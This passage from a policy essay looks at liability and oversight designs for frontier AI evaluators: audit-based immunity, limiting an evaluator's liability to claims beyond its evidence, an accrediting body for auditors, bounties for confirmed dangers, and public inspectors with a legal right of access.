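Rewarding developers for undergoing tests is riskier. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines proposals to give developers immunity from liability in return for measures such as third-party audits and disclosure. If the developer also controlled the audit, it could earn this immunity with a test that had little chance of finding anything, so the immunity would have to depend on the access the developer gave as well as on the result. The paper also considers no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. This would not in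 itself give developers a reason to allow evaluators more access.

### Holding evaluators to their own claims

Lawmakers could limit an evaluator's liability to claims that go beyond its evidence. In the example, an evaluator with poor access would be liable for writing that the model was safe, but not for writing that its test would have caught at most three in ten dangerous models. An evaluator could meet this standard with any level of access, because it controls what it writes. Accurate reports would also narrow the gap that Langenbucher describes between what the public expects of a certificate and what the gatekeeper checked.

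This form of liability probably suits today's evaluators best, but it would not by itself uncover more dangers. A precise warning helps only if a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it. An evaluator rarely knows its detection rate, so it would usually have to describe the untested possibilities in words. If courts punished small errors too harshly, evaluators might stop drawing any conclusions.

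*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could punish sloppy work that had not yet caused harm, which a lawsuit for damages generally can't do. It could also require evaluators to refuse tests with inadequate access. If all accredited evaluators had to refuse the same terms, a developer could not switch to a more lenient one.

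Cunningham would pay gatekeepers for good work as well as punish them for failure. A reward for each confirmed danger could attract evaluators to difficult work that liability would discourage. But it couldn't help them find a danger that no test the developer permits would reveal.

### Public inspectors

Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI, and wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers investigate their risks properly. An inspector with a legal right of access would not need the developer's invitation, so the developer could not limit what the inspector sees. The European Commission's new powers come close to this, but only for particular investigations.

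Government inspectors also have weaknesses. A government has to recruit people who understand frontier models, often in competition with the companies it inspects, and officials may come under political pressure. Liability is also unlikely to keep inspectors careful. After Wirecard collapsed, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that investors could not claim damages from the German state over its financial regulator's ban on betting against the company's shares. Lawmakers would have to hold inspectors to account in other ways, such as publishing their methods or having a second team repeat some of their tests.
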